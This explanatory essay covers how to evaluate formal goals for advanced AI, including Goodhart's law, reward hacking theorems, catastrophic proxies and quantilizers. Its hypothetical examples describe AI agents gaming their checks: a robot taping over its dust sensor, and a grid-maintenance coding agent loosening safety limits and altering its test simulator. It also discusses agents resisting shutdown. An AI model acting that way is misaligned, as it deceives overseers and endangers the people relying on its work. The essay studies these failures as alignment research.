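# How to judge a proposed formal goal for advanced AI

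## What is a formal goal, and why is it not enough for it to be precise and computable?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. One approach starts from a formal goal, an objective stated fully in mathematics that ranks or scores the outcomes an AI system may bring about. Examples range from the number of paperclips in existence to elaborate definitions of what a person would approve of after long reflection. Researchers have published many formal goals over the past 25 years, and most are exact enough for a mathematician to work with. A separate and harder question is whether the world would go well if a powerful system pursued one of them.

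The vocabulary comes from decision theory. An agent is a system that chooses actions by their expected contribution to a goal. A utility function gives every outcome a number, higher meaning more preferred. Since an agent rarely knows for certain what an action will lead to, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

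Here a is an action, o runs over the possible outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome given the action, and U(o) is its utility. An agent that always takes the action with the highest total is an expected-utility maximiser. The framework does not specify what the agent should value. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard notes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that utility functions can express any preferences that obey some intuitive assumptions, for instance that the preferences are not circular.

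A robot can sweep a dirty floor for an hour or do nothing. Sweeping cleans the floor with probability 0.8. If a clean floor has utility 1 and a dirty floor has utility 0, sweeping has an expected utility of 0.8 and doing nothing has an expected utility of 0, so the robot sweeps.

Most tasks involve more than one choice, and the standard model for these is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward, which is a number the agent receives at each step. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier. The agent maximises the expected sum of rewards, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

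Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for every hour in which its dust sensor reads clean, with a discount factor of 0.9 per hour, and a clean floor stays clean as long as the robot keeps sweeping. Starting with a clean floor is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. Let V be the value of starting with a dirty floor. The robot receives no reward in the first hour, after which the floor is clean with probability 0.8 and still dirty with probability 0.2. So V = 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × V), which gives V ≈ 8.78.

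Now we also let the robot stick tape over its sensor, which from then on always reads clean. The first hour again earns nothing and every later hour earns 1, so taping is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is more than 8.78. The floor stays dirty even though the robot's arithmetic is correct.

### What precision and computability buy

A goal is precise if its definition fixes a score for every case it covers. Two people who disagree about what the floor robot will do can work through the sum to find out who is right. Precision also makes proofs possible and lets a critic find a failure before anyone builds the machine. In an email exchange with Hibbard, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, complained that someone with an informal proposal can always answer a criticism by saying that the real algorithm will not have that problem (Yudkowsky 2006). He thought only Marcus Hutter's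 work was rigorous enough to rule this answer out.

A goal is computable if some program can return its score to any desired accuracy in finite time. Engineers can then run it, test it on examples and use it in training. A goal still counts as computable even if the program would need longer than the age of the universe to finish.

Some well-defined goals are not computable but can still be approximated. For example, a goal might score an agent by the length of the shortest program that reproduces its records, with shorter programs scoring higher. A search can keep finding shorter programs until it reaches the shortest one, but no general method can tell when it has, because a shorter candidate may still be running. Logicians call such quantities limit computable. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes them as the quantities that admit an anytime algorithm, which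 always has a current answer and improves it with more time, and proposes that any ideal of a perfect agent should at least be limit computable.

Other goals cannot even be approximated in this sense. For example, a goal might score an agent 1 if it delivers a program that gives an answer on every possible input, and 0 otherwise. This definition is clear, but no procedure's guesses settle on the right score in every case. Choosing actions can also be difficult when the score is easy to work out. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent whose score is the sum of its rewards, is not limit computable, while a version that comes within any chosen margin of the best expected reward is.

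### The case for formal goals

Tamsin Leake argued directly for formal goals in 2023 on behalf of Orthogonal, a European non-profit that works on the theory of agents. The plan is to write a mathematical goal that would lead to good worlds if an AI pursued it, and to design an AI that takes the goal as input and returns actions that pursue it. Orthogonal's preferred candidate is QACI, a goal that refers to the answers a human would give to questions.

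Leake objects to goals in ordinary words because the AI has to interpret them. The meaning of a goal such as "make people happy" depends on what "people" and "happy" correspond to in the system's model of the world, which changes as the system learns. After a round of self-improvement, those words may correspond to something else in the model, or to nothing. A mathematical expression has the same meaning whatever evaluates it, so we can test a mathematical goal with a thought experiment. We imagine a calculator with unlimited computing power that picks whatever action scores highest on the goal, and ask whether the calculator's actions would be desirable. If they would, the remaining task is to build a limited machine that does well enough on the goal. This test works even for an uncomputable goal, since the imagined calculator has no limits.

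This is a good argument for asking the question in mathematics, but it gives no reason to expect a favourable answer for any particular goal. Leake did not claim that it does, and estimated that the plan would fail in more than half of possible futures, perhaps in more than nine tenths. The plan also assumes a strong agent that pursues one coherent goal and takes that goal as an input, which Leake said did not yet exist. Someone who expects advanced AI to come from trained networks with no such input will find the first half of the plan less useful without the second.

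### Why precise goals are cheap

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from means to ends, which can serve any end. If the thesis is right, even great intelligence does not guarantee that an agent will notice a foolish goal and drop it.

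The thesis has caveats: a very simple system could not hold very complex motives, and an agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. According to Bostrom, even a philosopher who thinks that moral facts motivate anyone who fully grasps them can accept the thesis, because an agent might plan superbly yet lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp those facts. But this reply limits the thesis to a claim about which agents are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to build.

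Soares (2015) notes in *The Value Learning Problem* that people use contraception even though they understand that evolution "intended" sexual pleasure to serve reproduction. Similarly, a machine could work out exactly what its designers intended and have no reason to act on it unless they built it to do so.

Bostrom's examples of possible goals are to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, to calculate digits of pi for ever, and to maximise the number of paperclips. These are easy to state exactly, and Bostrom thought them easier to build into a machine than human values. Many more goals like these would be easy to write, so precision and computability are very weak requirements.

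### The dispute over recognised happiness

Unlike sand-counting, the goal in Hibbard's *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001) was a serious proposal, but it had a similar problem. Hibbard rejected rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics because rules are ambiguous, and he worried that a superintelligent machine might search them for loopholes. He wanted machines to have values that guide their learning instead. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines, which would receive positive reward when people are happy and negative reward when they are unhappy. The complex machines would also learn to predict future happiness and treat those predictions as values. Hibbard saw some of the dangers himself, and warned that maximising average happiness might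 reward killing unhappy people.

Once trained, such a recogniser is a fixed program that turns images and sounds into a score. The resulting goal is precise and computable, although nobody wrote its definition by hand.

In a 2006 draft book chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence with this goal would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. He later explained his reasoning in *Magical Categories*, partly by counting possible concepts. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures. A concept such as "smile" sorts every picture into yes or no, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Each labelled picture rules out half of the remaining concepts, so any realistic training set leaves an immense number that fit it perfectly. Some of these include only human smiles, and others also include molecular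 smileys. If no molecular smiley appeared in training, which concept the machine learns depends on how it generalises. Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with an old story, which he could not trace to a source, about a neural network that seemed to have learned to spot camouflaged tanks but had actually learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

Hibbard thought the objection absurd. He replied by email that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, recognisers will be more accurate than people and won't mistake a smiley for a human face (Hibbard, 2006). He added in *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006) that Yudkowsky's scenario contradicts itself, because it needs a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a human face.

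Yudkowsky replied that being able to tell two things apart is different from sorting them the way someone hopes. A superintelligence could tell a smiley from a face, but its reward would still come from whatever recogniser code the engineers installed, and it would not return that code for correction when the result would disappoint them. This seems right for a hard-wired recogniser. The floor robot's model of the world also includes the tape on its sensor, but that knowledge does not lower its reward.

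Hibbard's better answer was to replace hard-wiring with learning. In 2004 he had already proposed running two learning processes together. One learns to recognise people and their happiness, and is rewarded when the people it currently recognises agree with it. The other learns how to behave, and is rewarded for happiness as the first process currently recognises it. Hibbard (2006) argued in a further email that humans agree very widely about what is a human being, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them will learn to classify as they do. This somewhat weakens the counting argument, because the machine keeps receiving new labels as new cases come up. But it also rewards the machine for producing human agreement, and Yudkowsky expected the machine to mass-produce whatever fitted its current concept of a programmer saying yes. He thought that even a flawless concept of a human smile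 would not help, since a machine with enough power could fix real faces into permanent smiles.

Hibbard later withdrew the proposal for a different reason. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded that the AI would maximise its reward by modifying humans to be easier to satisfy, and called the smiley-face argument moot. Soares, who replaces the smileys with cheap animatronic figures, reports in a footnote that Hibbard has acknowledged the flaw. That is not quite accurate, because Hibbard still considered the smiley claim mistaken in the 2012 note. But the two failures are similar, because in both the AI finds an easy way to raise a number that had previously gone up only when people were actually happy.

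### What else a goal needs

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one that can serve the same purpose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* entry gives the concept of a planet as an example. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union defined a planet as a body that orbits the sun, has enough mass to be nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. This definition excluded Pluto but kept the other eight planets.

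Carnap named four requirements. The new concept should be similar to the old one, so that it preserves the uses that mattered, and it should be exact. It should also be fruitful, which means roughly that it figures in many general laws or theorems. Finally, it should be simple, though simplicity counts only once the other requirements are met. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on Carnap stresses that each is a matter of degree and that he did not offer the list as complete. Similarity can be sacrificed for the other requirements. For example, biologists stopped counting whales as fish because a narrower concept of fish was more useful in biology.

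Exactness is thus one of four requirements, and meeting it is little evidence that a definition meets the other three. Alan Turing's definition of computability did well on all four, and *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) treats it as the model of a successful explication. The paper also finds that no single definition does as well for the related idea of feasible computation, meaning computation that a machine can carry out in practice, and the same seems true of most intuitive concepts. Happiness and human welfare, like feasibility, seem unlikely to have a single definition as good as Turing's.

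Carnap also held that an explication can only be better or worse for a purpose, not simply correct. Writers on AI have begun to apply his requirements in this way. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) uses all four to compare rival definitions of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which deals with claims that some system has reached human-level general intelligence, judges a definition by its purpose. A definition meant to settle such claims fails, however precise it is, if a company can satisfy it on a narrow set of tasks of its own choosing. A definition meant to trigger safety measures early can allow some false alarms.

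A formal goal is unusual because an agent will act on it. Peter Strawson objected to Carnap that replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one changes the subject instead of solving the philosopher's problem. This matters little in astronomy, where people can go on calling Pluto a planet whatever the scientific definition. But when an agent pursues the replacement, the differences between the two concepts affect what happens to people. Carnap did not design his requirements for this case, and five further criteria cover what they miss.

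Robustness to optimisation requires that outcomes stay good as optimisation pressure rises, meaning as the agent searches harder and more widely for high scores. Fit with considered judgements requires that what the goal ranks highest agrees with what people value after reflection. A goal can meet one requirement without the other. It may rank the right outcome first but dreadful ones just below it, where an imperfect search could easily end. A goal that gives every outcome the same score is unaffected by optimisation pressure, but it gives the agent no basis for choosing between outcomes.

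A corrigible goal gives an agent no incentive to resist, evade or provoke correction or shutdown. Even a goal that closely matches people's values can fail to be corrigible, because an agent usually achieves less of its goal if someone switches it off.

A goal with stable reference keeps referring to the intended things in the world as the agent learns or modifies itself. A goal might suit people's values under today's physics but no longer refer to anything once the agent adopts a better theory. A Markov decision process hides this problem because it places the agent outside its environment and fixes the list of states in advance. *Embedded Agency* (2019) surveys the difficulties that arise when the agent is a physical part of the world it reasons about, made of parts that can change.

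A goal is trainable if engineers can make a real system pursue it as written. Even if a goal meets every other criterion, training could produce a system that pursues something else.

The most familiar proposal to test in this way is reward maximisation, the goal of making the expected sum of a numerical signal over time as large as possible. Two others are empowerment, which measures how much an agent's or a person's actions can influence what happens next, and compression progress, the number of bits an agent saves in encoding its past observations when its model of them improves. Each of these can be written in a line or two of mathematics. Goals defined by reference to human judgement, such as QACI, are much less simple but are meant to stay closer to what people want.

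## Does the goal stay good when it is pursued with great power?

The floor-cleaning robot's sensor stopped being a reliable measure of clean floors once the robot could use tape. A goal that matched people's values exactly would be robust to optimisation, but nobody has written one down, so in practice the question is about proxies, which are goals that only partly match what people want.

### Goodhart's law

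In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in the UK, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers rely on them for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

Regressional Goodhart is the simplest form of Goodhart's law. If a measure equals the goal plus some random error, choosing the highest measurement tends to select a large error as well as a large amount of the goal. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. The effect occurs with every inexact measure, but it is often mild, because the top-scoring option is worse than its score suggests but still better on average than the others. *On Goodhart's law, with an application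 to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) finds that the harm depends on how common very large errors are. With normally distributed errors, which are almost never huge, the harm is slight. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's distribution, a higher score is correlated with a lower value of the goal among the top-scoring cases.

In extremal Goodhart, the highest scores occur under conditions where the old relationship between the score and the goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds faster than it was built for, so a link between readings and storm damage based on ordinary weather will fail in a hurricane. The change can be abrupt, which makes extremal Goodhart harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart.

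In causal Goodhart, acting on the measure breaks its connection with the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example in which informative answers tend to be both longer and better. A language model that learns to score highly on a measure influenced by length will then write longer answers that are no more informative. Similarly, an agent that pursues compression progress could feed itself encrypted data and then look up the key.

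Adversarial Goodhart involves other agents with goals of their own. According to a well-known and possibly untrue story, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Gao and colleagues did not expect this variant in their experiments, because in 2022 their models were too weak to manipulate the measure on purpose.

More power makes all four worse, but we can't determine from the classification how much worse, or whether a particular proxy will do more harm than good. We would need a model of the agent and the world to do that.

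### Goals that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the state of the world as several attributes that people care about. More of each is better, but resources are limited, so at some point more of one means less of another. The agent's goal covers only some of the attributes.

Their example is a system that recommends content online. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the total value is the sum of the four. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The best state therefore has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the system starts with 3 each of revenue and engagement quality and 6 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 18. If the goal counts only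 revenue and engagement quality, the total may at first rise towards 20 as the system shifts resources to those two. But the goal's score is highest when revenue and engagement quality are both about 7.1 and the other two are zero, which gives a total of only 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this pattern is general. If the agent settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the goal is at its minimum there, because otherwise the agent could reduce it a little further and use the freed resources for something the goal counts. They also give conditions under which the loss becomes arbitrarily large. Any large enough change to the world, in any direction, must lead to a state that is impossible or bad, and at least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough. The result doesn't depend on which attributes are missing or which search method the agent uses.

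Neth (2026) argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that these conditions are too weak in one way and too strong in another. They are too weak because an attribute's lower limit may prevent serious harm. In Neth's example, people value happiness and beauty equally, but an agent maximises only happiness and ends up with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. That is worse than starting with 3 units of each but slightly better than starting with 2 of each. The conditions are too strong because they exclude every view on which things can get only so bad, although proxies can clearly fail on those views too.

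Neth proposes a simpler condition: some attribute missing from the proxy goal is above its minimum today, and every state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present. If this holds, maximising the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than doing nothing. The condition seems plausible in many cases. A university department that counts only publications might gain from publishing more papers that are slightly less significant, but no number of papers would make up for minimal significance. However, the result doesn't establish how soon the harm begins.

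A more important objection for formal goals is that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that omit some attributes. A proxy could instead cover every attribute in a simplified way, for instance by giving them equal weight when some matter more than others. A careful designer would probably aim for a goal like this.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines this suggestion for proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but may trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. An agent with such a goal moves towards efficient states, where one attribute can rise only if another falls. But for any efficient state, some proxy of this kind ranks it highest. Suppose an AI system runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If it values satisfaction too little, it will choose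 the most extreme efficient option, which is to buy the cheapest ingredients and serve as many meals as possible to customers who hate the food. Covering every attribute is therefore enough only if the worst efficient state is acceptable.

### Is any proxy completely safe?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when it is safe to optimise a proxy by any amount and along any path. A proxy is hackable if one policy (a rule for choosing actions) scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true goal. Otherwise it is unhackable, and raising its expected score can never lower the expected score on the true goal.

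Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it scores cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that gives 1 point each for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it uncleaned.

This safety disappears if the robot can also act at random. Let policy A clean only the attic, while policy B always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom with probability 0.9. A scores 1 on the proxy and B scores 0.9, but their true values are 1 and 1.9.

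Skalse and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in general. If the agent may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it orders all policies exactly as the true goal does, or if one of the two goals gives every policy the same score. This is because an expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. Policies with equal scores therefore lie on a flat surface, and goals with different weights have surfaces that tilt differently. The two goals disagree about policies that lie between these surfaces, and some policies always lie there when all random policies are available.

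Skalse and colleagues show that a useful unhackable proxy always exists if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) do not all lie on one line.

This definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A single disagreement makes a proxy hackable, even if the loss is tiny or no realistic search would find it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a weaker test, which counts a proxy as hackable only if the policy that scores best on the proxy has a lower true reward than some base policy, such as typical human driving. This is closer to what robustness to optimisation requires. People can tolerate a proxy that sometimes prefers the slightly worse of two good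 options, but they need to know how bad the outcome could be.

### How small an error can be catastrophic?

Cross and colleagues address this for an agent whose power grows without limit. They define an optimiser as a procedure that takes a goal, a starting probability for each state of the world, and a number k for optimising power. At k = 0 the probabilities stay as they were. The expected score never falls as k rises, and in the limit nearly all the probability lies on states that score as close to the maximum as one likes. One example is the Boltzmann optimiser, which multiplies each state's starting probability by an exponential factor and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

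P(x) ∝ p(x) × e^(k × g(x))

Here p(x) is the starting probability of state x and g(x) is its score on the agent's goal.

A goal is catastrophic if expected human value falls to the lowest possible level as k grows, for every optimiser and every starting distribution that gives all states some chance. This definition is demanding because it excludes goals that lead to disaster under only some optimisers.

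In the simplest model, the world has finitely many states, and both people and the agent rate each state from 0 to 1. The designers can guarantee that the two ratings differ on at most a fraction β of the states. If people rate no state as perfect, a catastrophic goal can satisfy this guarantee whenever β is at least 1 divided by the number of states, which is enough to allow one wrong rating. The proof uses a goal that gives the state people like least a rating of 1 and rates every other state as people do.

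In their example, an AI system controls two switches at a railway junction. People would most like both trains to go straight on, which they rate 0.9. They rate the outcome 0.7 if only train 2 turns, 0.4 if only train 1 turns, and 0 if both turn, because the trains then crash. The AI system's ratings are the same, except that it rates the crash 1.

If all four states start out equally likely, the expected human value is (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.4 + 0) / 4 = 0.50. At a power of 10, the Boltzmann optimiser chooses the crash about 70% of the time, and the expected human value is about 0.26. As the power increases without limit, the expected human value approaches 0.

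The starting point also matters. If the crash begins with a probability of only 1% and the other three states share the rest equally, optimisation helps at first:

| Optimising power | Correct ratings, equal start | Crash rated 1, equal start | Crash rated 1, crash 1% likely at start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.81 |
| 30 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
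| No limit | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

An engineer who tested the system only at powers up to 10 would see steady improvement in the last column and have no reason to expect the later collapse.

The guarantee is harder to provide for larger systems. A junction with 20 two-way switches has more than a million states, so the designers would need an error rate below one in a million, which here means no errors.

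People who regard many states as perfect are much easier to serve safely. If their ratings take at least three different values, a catastrophic goal must underrate every perfect state and overrate the worst state. For example, if 100 out of 1,000 states are perfect, the goal must be wrong about at least 101 states.

Cross and colleagues also consider a world that varies continuously, such as one described by the positions of atoms in a box. Here the designers can guarantee that the agent's ratings are within some tolerance of the human ones except in a small fraction of cases. However small the tolerance and the fraction, some catastrophic goal still meets this guarantee. Its ratings can match the human ones almost everywhere but spike to the maximum score at the state people like least. Random tests will almost always miss a thin enough spike, but a sufficiently powerful search for high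 scores will find it.

### How much must a safe goal contain?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) analyze the problem in terms of information. They study goals that score only outcomes, not how an agent achieves them. The designer fixes the goal in advance. The agent then learns how the world works and adopts whichever policy scores highest.

Marklund and colleagues compare two ways of acting without any knowledge of human values. One is an uninformed policy, such as a robot controlled by an untrained neural network. The robot will probably fall over, which is useless but leaves the world about as good as it is now. The other is a highly capable agent that maximises an arbitrary goal, and it may rearrange the world into something nobody wants. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set between the results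 of these two.

Their main theorem gives a minimum for the number of bits of information about people's values that a goal must contain if it is to stay above the threshold:

I ≥ (1 / p) × D(v ‖ b)

Here v is the safety threshold, and b is a baseline term, which is the average true value achieved by the best arbitrary goal plus half its standard deviation. The attainability p measures how likely a capable agent is to succeed if it tries to produce one particular outcome. It is an average over the ways the world might turn out to be, for whichever outcome is easiest to attain. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are:

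D(v ‖ b) = v × log₂(v / b) + (1 − v) × log₂((1 − v) / (1 − b))

With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline term of 0.01, this KL factor is about 2.3 bits. If the attainability is one in a million, the goal needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, roughly the plain text of a short novel. If it is one in a trillion, the minimum is about 290 gigabytes.

A simple case shows why the bound holds. Suppose that each outcome is either safe or unsafe, that safe ones are rare, and that knowing whether one outcome is safe reveals nothing about any other. We sort the outcomes at random into a million groups, only one of which will be attainable. The designer does not know which, so the goal has to rank a reasonable outcome first in every group. Raising the chance that a group's first choice is safe from 1% to 50% takes 2.3 bits, so doing this for every group takes about 2.3 million bits.

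Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its goal rewards fewer outages and good results in periodic simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, and it modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. Engineers could rule out this strategy once they thought of it, but there are too many possible strategies to list in advance.

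They suggest that the grid company would have to provide too much information for this to be practical. A single outcome is a complete record of future requests, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify, and the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. This estimate seems too high, because the KL factor reflects the bits needed to pick out a safe outcome rather than describe one in full. The factor also grows slowly, and is still only about 14 bits when the baseline term is one in a billion instead of one in a hundred. The strength of the bound therefore depends mostly on the attainability being tiny, and whether it really is depends on the theorem's assumptions.

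### Are the assumptions realistic?

The most doubtful assumption is that the values of different outcomes are independent. People who learn that one blackout is bad can infer that others are too, and a trained system can generalise in a similar way. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version of the theorem, which groups outcomes into categories. All outcomes in a category have the same value, which is independent of the values of other categories. Attainability in the formula then means the chance of producing any outcome in a given category.

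This makes a large difference if the categories are broad. If a capable agent could reach some category half the time, the minimum in the example above would fall from 2.3 million bits to fewer than five.

Marklund and colleagues reply that a category may be no easier to attain than a single outcome. But their argument assumes that an agent that can produce one outcome in a category can produce all of them, which is implausible for a broad category. For example, a competent grid operator can almost certainly keep the power on, but cannot choose exactly what every customer will do and what every log entry will contain.

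However, the outcomes within a broad category are rarely all equally good. For example, "the lights stay on" includes futures in which the agent has disabled the protective shutdowns and a much larger failure is coming. The bound is therefore high if people's values depend on many fine details and low if a few broad distinctions are enough. The theorem doesn't establish which is true. Either way, the bound is only a minimum, and a goal can contain plenty of information about human values and still be unsafe.

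Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, start from the opposite assumption, that success on some requirements can carry over to others. Their designer replaces the single goal with many specific requirements, each with its own test cases and passing threshold. For a self-driving car, one requirement might be to drive much as people do on ordinary roads, and another to avoid collisions in hazardous situations. Exceeding a threshold earns no extra credit, so smoother driving on empty roads cannot compensate for hitting a pedestrian.

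The designers can then check a finished system against requirements it has never seen. They need about 3,500 new requirements and 70,000 test cases to estimate how much worse the system does on the full range of requirements than on the ones used in training. Performance is measured by the average squared shortfall, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the estimate is accurate to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. The number of requirements and test cases needed does not grow with the size of the model.

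This is far more encouraging than the bound of Marklund and colleagues, but it only covers averages, so an estimate with that margin could miss a complete failure on one requirement in 20. The designers can reduce the risk by giving hazards more weight in the tests, though this only works for hazards they have thought of.

A different doubt about the results of Cross and colleagues is that they concern worst cases. The results prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues point out that their thin spike is not a natural error, and that calculating the probability of catastrophe would require assumptions about which goals training tends to produce. Trained networks seem to favour simple functions, which may make isolated spikes unlikely.

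Still, natural errors can also be severe. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can either stay in a state where it has something useful only as a means, or pursue what people ultimately want. Achieving what people want earns a very large reward, but to get it the agent must spend a long time in an ordinary state that earns little. If the proxy gives even slight credit for having the means, the agent gets a higher average score by staying in the first state permanently. People often confuse means with ends, so a goal inferred from human judgements could easily contain this error.

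The theorem of Marklund and colleagues covers every goal that contains too little information, not just worst-case proxies. Its weakness is the independence assumption, which Cross and colleagues do not need. Together, these results make it unlikely that a goal will be robust simply because it is nearly right, but they do not show that every imperfect goal leads to disaster.

### Optimising less

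All these catastrophes require a great deal of optimisation, so another response is to use less of it. Soft maximisation means favouring higher-scoring actions without always taking the highest-scoring one. In the version that Marklund and colleagues study, the agent balances a high score against staying close to a safe starting distribution:

choose P to maximise λ × (expected score) − D(P ‖ P₀)

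P₀ is the uniform distribution over the best uninformed policies, D measures how far the agent's new distribution P departs from it, and λ sets the optimisation pressure. The solution is again the Boltzmann formula, applied to policies instead of states.

A theorem called Goldilocks' Law shows that if a designer can provide any number of bits above zero, however small, some goal within that limit and some level of pressure will together do better than the starting point. The only condition is that some of the starting policies may turn out to be better than others. A small amount of pressure λ changes the true value by roughly λ times the covariance between the proxy score and the true value among the starting policies, so gentle optimisation helps if better policies tend to score even slightly higher.

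In the railway example, if the crash starts with a probability of 1%, the agent's ratings and people's ratings are positively correlated, and expected human value rises at first. If all four states start out equally likely, their covariance is slightly negative, and even gentle optimisation lowers expected human value.

Goldilocks' Law does not specify the right level of pressure. In the railway example the best level is about 9, but finding it requires knowing the human ratings, and a designer who could supply those would not need a proxy. Neth suggests optimising a proxy until things start to get worse, then stopping and looking for a better one. This requires only a general sense of whether life is improving, but harm may appear too late, and the method works only if the agent lets people stop it.

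Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study a more active version, in which people regularly replace the proxy with one based on the attributes that currently matter most. Each step then makes things better if the agent changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up and gives up other attributes only to gain more of an attribute included in the proxy. Neth objects that choosing these attributes would require measuring the same values that people could not measure in the first place.

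Jessica Taylor proposed a different kind of limit in 2016. A quantilizer, as Cross and colleagues describe it, selects an action from the top fraction q of actions instead of taking the best one. Its designers choose a base distribution, such as the actions a human might take in the same situation. If q is 0.1, the quantilizer ranks the actions by score, keeps the top tenth of the base distribution, and picks from it at random.

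However wrong the goal is, a quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Suppose a quantilizer with q = 0.1 controls the railway junction, and the crash has a base probability of 1%. The top tenth of the distribution consists of the crash (1%) and both trains going straight (9%), so the quantilizer crashes the trains 10% of the time, and the expected human value is 0.81. A full maximiser with the same goal would crash them every time.

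The protection depends on the crash being unlikely under the base distribution. If the crash is as likely as each of the other three states, its probability is 25%, and the same quantilizer always chooses it. The guarantee also weakens over a series of choices. A sequence of ten actions, each from the top tenth, can be up to ten billion times as likely as under the base distribution.

The limit that makes a quantilizer safer also makes it less useful. If a human would find a cure for a disease only once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will do so at most once in 100 million. A smaller q can make both rare successes and rare disasters more likely, and as q approaches zero the quantilizer becomes an ordinary maximiser. A quantilizer with a fixed q is not an optimiser as Cross and colleagues define the term, because its choices never concentrate entirely on the highest scores.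 Their theorems about catastrophic goals therefore do not apply to it, and they recommend research into designs of this kind.

Robustness to optimisation thus depends on both the goal and how it is pursued. Leake's test, in which an unlimited calculator takes the highest-scoring action, is the strictest version. A goal that fails it may still be useful for a quantilizer with a good base distribution, or for an agent that people can stop early. A proposal that relies on such a limit should specify it as exactly as the goal and explain why the agent would keep to it. If the base distribution includes building a more powerful system that maximises the same goal without limits, a quantilizer will sometimes do that too.

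## Does the goal agree with what people value after reflection?

The railway calculations assumed a correct list of human ratings. Nobody has such a list for the world as a whole, so a designer needs another standard for judging whether a goal agrees with what people value. First reactions are unsuitable because they are often ill-informed and contradict one another. Moral philosophers usually start from considered judgements, which people make in conditions that favour getting the answer right, and then revise these judgements and general principles to fit each other.

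### Reflective equilibrium

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described this method in 1955 as a way to justify rules of logic. We accept a rule of inference if it fits the particular inferences we think are good, and we give up an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to give up. For example, a gambler who has just seen five heads in a row may feel that tails is due. If she accepts that one toss does not affect the next, and this rule fits many other cases, she should drop the feeling.

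John Rawls applied the method to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and named it reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* entry, people make a considered judgement in Rawls's sense when they are well informed, are not frightened or upset, and have nothing to gain or lose from the answer. They reach equilibrium by revising their judgements, their principles, or both until the two agree.

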